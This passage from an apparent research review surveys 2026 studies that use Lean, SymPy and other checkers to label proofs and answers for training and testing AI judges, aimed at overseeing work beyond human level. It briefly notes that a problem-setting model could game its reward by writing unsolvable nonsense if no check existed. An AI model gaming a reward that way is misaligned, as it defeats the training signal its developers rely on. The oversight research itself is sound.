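Researchers have begun to train and test models on labels from proof checkers, mostly in 2026. The results are encouraging for training, but human experts could solve nearly all the test problems given enough time.

### Labels for the steps of a written proof

A model that judges written proofs needs examples in which someone has marked each step right or wrong, which experts can do only slowly. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions written by three leading models, mostly to olympiad problems. Mathematicians, most with advanced degrees, marked all 1,860 steps with the official solutions to refer to. This took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

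The researchers then had 29 models judge the same steps. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right steps and on wrong ones) of 86.5%. Many weaker models scored little better than chance because they accepted nearly every step. The problems are very hard, but the expert annotators could still tell which steps were right.

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean instead of experts to label proof steps. They gave Claude models about 17,800 theorem statements, mostly competition-style problems, and asked for proofs in which every sentence came with a matching Lean step. The models never saw Lean's response, so they could not repair their mistakes. The researchers labeled every step before the first one Lean rejected "correct", and labeled that step and all later ones "incorrect". After filtering, they had 10,634 proofs with 152,005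 labeled steps. At the pace of the Hard2Verify annotators, labeling these steps by hand would have taken about 40,000 hours, though they were probably easier to judge.

The "incorrect" labels are less reliable than the "correct" ones because a rejection shows only that the certificate failed, as with a rejected SAT proof. In one proof, the model had to find a number larger than an arbitrary bound and tried 1. Lean rejected the step, which was mathematically wrong. In another, the model argued correctly that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever *d* divides *n*, but Lean rejected the step because it cited a library theorem in a form that the installed version of Mathlib did not accept.

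The researchers used a second model call to separate mathematical errors from purely formal ones and to check that the prose in accepted proofs matched the Lean code. They had Claude Opus 5 audit a sample without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labeled incorrect. In response, the researchers removed every proof whose first failure belonged to one of four mostly formal categories. In the two most common categories that remained, Opus 5 had judged 26 of 60 rejected steps to be sound. Opus 5 can also be wrong, but a large share of the "incorrect" labels may be mistaken.

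### Lean's labels against human labels

Training on these labels still worked well. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to judge proofs. One copy was trained on LeanPRM and the other on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human-labeled steps from solutions to shorter mathematics problems. Both had the same training recipe and number of updates. The table gives their scores out of 100. Each test has its own scoring rule, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

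| Test | Source of the test labels | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | Lean and a model | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | Experts | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | Human graders | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | Errors inserted by a model, checked by people | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | People | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

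Training on Lean's labels gave higher scores on four of the five tests, by 4.1 to 14.4 points, and a lower score on ProcessBench, by 8.1 points. The largest gain, on LeanPRM-Bench, is the least informative because the test labels come from the same process as the training labels and share its mistakes. The gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence because people supplied the test labels independently.

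The researchers suspect their model did worse on ProcessBench because their labels count a true but unjustified step as wrong, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. In a longer training run, the number of steps the model flagged too early rose from 158 to 379. That fits their explanation, but training on sound steps labeled "incorrect" could have the same effect.

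The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the label source. LeanPRM contains full proofs, which resemble the material in Hard2Verify more closely than PRM800K's short solutions do, and that similarity could also explain the gain. The researchers did not train on the same proofs with labels from a model or from people, which would have separated the two effects. The practical gain was also modest. When choosing among 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, the model trained on LeanPRM picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the copy trained on PRM800K and 32.4% for a random choice.

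All these problems are within reach of human experts. But the trained model reads only prose at test time, with no formal proof, so the study gives direct evidence that a model can learn from a checker's labels to judge arguments that come without a certificate.

### Solving problems and judging answers

A model that becomes better at solving problems does not necessarily become a better judge. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. As a judge, it scored 48.3 on LeanPRM-Bench, almost the same as before the training, and did slightly worse than the original model on the other four tests.

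Learning to write proofs can even make a model's answers less accurate. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) describes training a small model on 3,000 certified logic problems to say whether a conclusion follows from some premises. A model that also had to write a proof gave the right label less often than one trained on the answers alone. It also tended to write proofs for "neutral" problems, in which the premises neither establish the conclusion nor contradict it. The problems are laborious at most, but the model still rarely proved the deeper ones. It proved at most 8% of the hard problems in one outside benchmark.

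When Pandit and colleagues compared different models, the best judges were roughly the models best at solving hard problems. This closer connection is compatible with the training results, because a more capable model may be better at both tasks even if practice at one does little to improve the other.

They also had the three models that wrote the solutions judge their own work, and concluded that judging is usually easier than solving. On most problems, a model judged a higher share of steps correctly than it had got right when writing. But a model could make the two shares equal just by accepting every step, because it would then judge correctly exactly the steps it had got right. The result therefore shows that the models catch some of their own errors, but not that a weak judge can supervise a much stronger solver.

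### Proofs and refutations from a Lean prover

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built the EasyProver system around one of Anthropic's Claude models, without training the model further. EasyProver splits a problem among many agents, more than 300 for the hardest proofs, and counts a proof only if it passes Comparator. It proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a North American competition for undergraduates, and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. People have solved all of these problems, and the model may have seen informal solutions to some of them in training. That could make the score a less reliable measure of the model's ability, but it doesn't affect whether the labels are right, because a memorized solution still has to pass the kernel.

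EasyProver can also try to prove a statement's negation. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 conditions that arise in verifying real software, it found 588 proofs and 9 refutations. The refutations label 9 of the 12 conditions it did not prove, whether a condition is false because the software is faulty or because the condition was misstated.

The researchers made a harder test because existing ones had become too easy. A model wrote solutions to programming exercises in Rust, and Aeneas, the tool behind con-ron's proof, translated them into Lean. Another model wrote statements about what each program does. EasyProver, given 30 minutes per statement, proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000, or 52.7%. It proved 66.7% of the statements for exercises rated "Easy" and 37.6% for those rated "Hard". The type of statement made a bigger difference than the difficulty rating. EasyProver proved 84.1% of statements about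 edge cases and 31.0% of explicit contracts, which set out what a program requires and guarantees.

An expert could write such a proof for a program of this size, but the work is laborious and few would want to do it 2,000 times. The prover has to show, for example, that no number overflows its 32 or 64 bits and that no loop reads past the end of a list.

The sample as it stands would be a poor test of judgment, because all 1,054 labels are "true" and a model that always answers "true" would get a perfect score. The researchers left out statements that they had asked the model to make false and those that a quick search for counterexamples had refuted, and EasyProver reported no refutations among the rest. So far the results show only how well EasyProver finds proofs. To test judgment, an experimenter could put the false statements back, have EasyProver refute them, and ask another model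 for its verdict on each statement without showing it the proofs.

### Making problems with known answers

A checker can also help a model to invent problems harder than it can solve. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a small model, a setter and a solver. The setter writes an integral together with its answer, and the algebra program SymPy differentiates the answer to see whether it gives back the original expression. For example, it is not obvious how to integrate

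(eˣ(2*x* + 1) − 1) / (2√*x*),

but anyone who knows the basic rules can differentiate √*x*(eˣ − 1) and confirm that it is the answer.

The setter earns a reward only if the answer passes this check, and the reward grows with the share of the solver's attempts that fail. Without the check, the setter could earn the full reward by writing unsolvable nonsense. Early in training, the setter mainly learned to write valid problems, and the share of valid ones rose from 30.6% to 65.2%. After that, the problems became harder, and the solver's success rate on valid problems fell from 42.0% to 17.6%.

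The researchers compared this method with R-Zero, which takes the solver's most common answer as correct, and with a solver trained in the ordinary way on a fixed set of problems. The table shows how often each solver got an integral right on one attempt.

| Solver | Competition | Qualifier | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.8% | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Fixed set of problems | 38.8% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
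| R-Zero, three rounds | 30.5% | 62.0% | 51.0% |
| Checked problems, three rounds | 51.0% | 74.6% | 67.8% |

R-Zero did worse than ordinary training on all three tests. A majority vote can record a wrong answer, and it can't supply a label for a problem the solver always gets wrong. With SymPy, such problems made up 8.7% of those generated by the third round.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers did not equalize total compute. After one round, checked problems beat the fixed set by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and the next two rounds added less than 4 points. On general mathematics, where a language model, rather than SymPy, judged validity, the advantage over ordinary training after one round was only 1.4 points. SymPy's better checking may explain part of the gap between these two advantages, but the subjects also differ.

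The integrals became harder partly because they got longer, with the average valid expression growing from 24 to 44 symbols and operations. Nobody tested whether people could solve them, but experts probably could with enough work. The solver's answers are also easy to check by differentiation, so its success doesn't show that it can judge answers that nobody can check.

### Using a reliable check sparingly

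When checks are resource-intensive, an experimenter may want to use them only on doubtful answers. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) had a language model score each answer between 0 and 1. Their system accepted answers with high scores, rejected those with low ones and sent the rest to a stronger check. It also sent a small random share of the high- and low-scoring answers to the stronger check, because otherwise nobody would find out when those scores were wrong.

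For 4×4 Sudokus, the strong check was a program that compared each move with the puzzle's only solution. Checking every move solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The selective system solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, while the low-compute score alone solved 33.6%. For competition mathematics, the "strong" check was GPT-4o comparing the answer with a recorded one. Both tests are therefore well within human ability, and the mathematics check would not work on a problem with no known answer.

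This study tests a judge on answers without proofs, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as the mathematics got harder. Right answers scored an average of 0.57 higher than wrong ones on problems at the second of five difficulty levels, but 0.37 higher at the fifth. If the decline continues above human level, this kind of judge will be least useful on the problems where reliable checks are hardest to get.

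### Tests made of open problems

Some benchmarks consist of unsolved problems, so they go beyond what human experts have managed. They are also useful for oversight research because no solution can be in a model's training data before someone finds one. This removes Burns and colleagues' worry that a model may be drawing on something people had already written.

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents 113 problems, most of them unsolved, each with a program that tests proposed answers. *The Endless Exam* (2026) asks for mathematical constructions and scores their quality on a scale with no upper limit, so a model can score higher than the best published result.

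However, programs written to check individual problems can miss correct solutions. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that another benchmark, Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, had to drop two problems in July 2026 because this risk was too high. Such programs also can confirm that an object has the required properties but not that no such object exists. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the benchmark's own estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution. *OEIS Open* and FrontierMath Erdős avoid this second problem by requiring formal proofs, which can settle a question either way.

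All these benchmarks measure whether a model can produce a solution that passes a check. They don't test whether it can judge which of two unproved conjectures is more likely to be true, or whether a written argument is sound.

### The experiment that is still missing

Burns and colleagues made an early attempt at part of this design in their weak-to-strong study. They trained models on a weaker model's answers to chess puzzles and scored the first move against the recorded solution. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Uzunoğlu and colleagues still scored chess against a recorded best move in 2026.

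No published study seems to have trained a model on human-level problems and then scored its unproved answers against certified labels beyond human level. The table shows which parts of that experiment each study included.

| Study | Trains on problems within human reach | Certified test labels | Test problems beyond experts | Scores answers that carry no proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
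| *Certify What You Plant* | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Lai and colleagues | Yes | For integrals | No | No, since a program can check each answer |
| Ganguly and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pandit and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kiyani and colleagues | No | For Sudoku | No | Yes |
| Burns and colleagues, chess | Yes, with a weak model's labels | Mostly not | No | Yes |
| *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski and Bloom | No | Yes | Yes | No |

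Existing studies have very few certified labels beyond human level. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of 68 Erdős problems, which gives two labels, far too few to compare training methods. Better provers will produce more, but they will probably solve the easier open problems first.

SAT formulas don't have this shortage. An experimenter can generate thousands of formulas that no person could solve by hand, then certify the answer to each one. All the programs needed for the full experiment already exist.

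Large formulas seem a reasonable place to start testing oversight of work that is beyond human supervisors largely because of its length, such as a million lines of code. A person with unlimited time and paper could follow a solver's steps on a large formula. An open conjecture is different, because experts may lack an idea that no amount of time would supply. A method that works on large formulas could therefore still fail where a new idea is needed.
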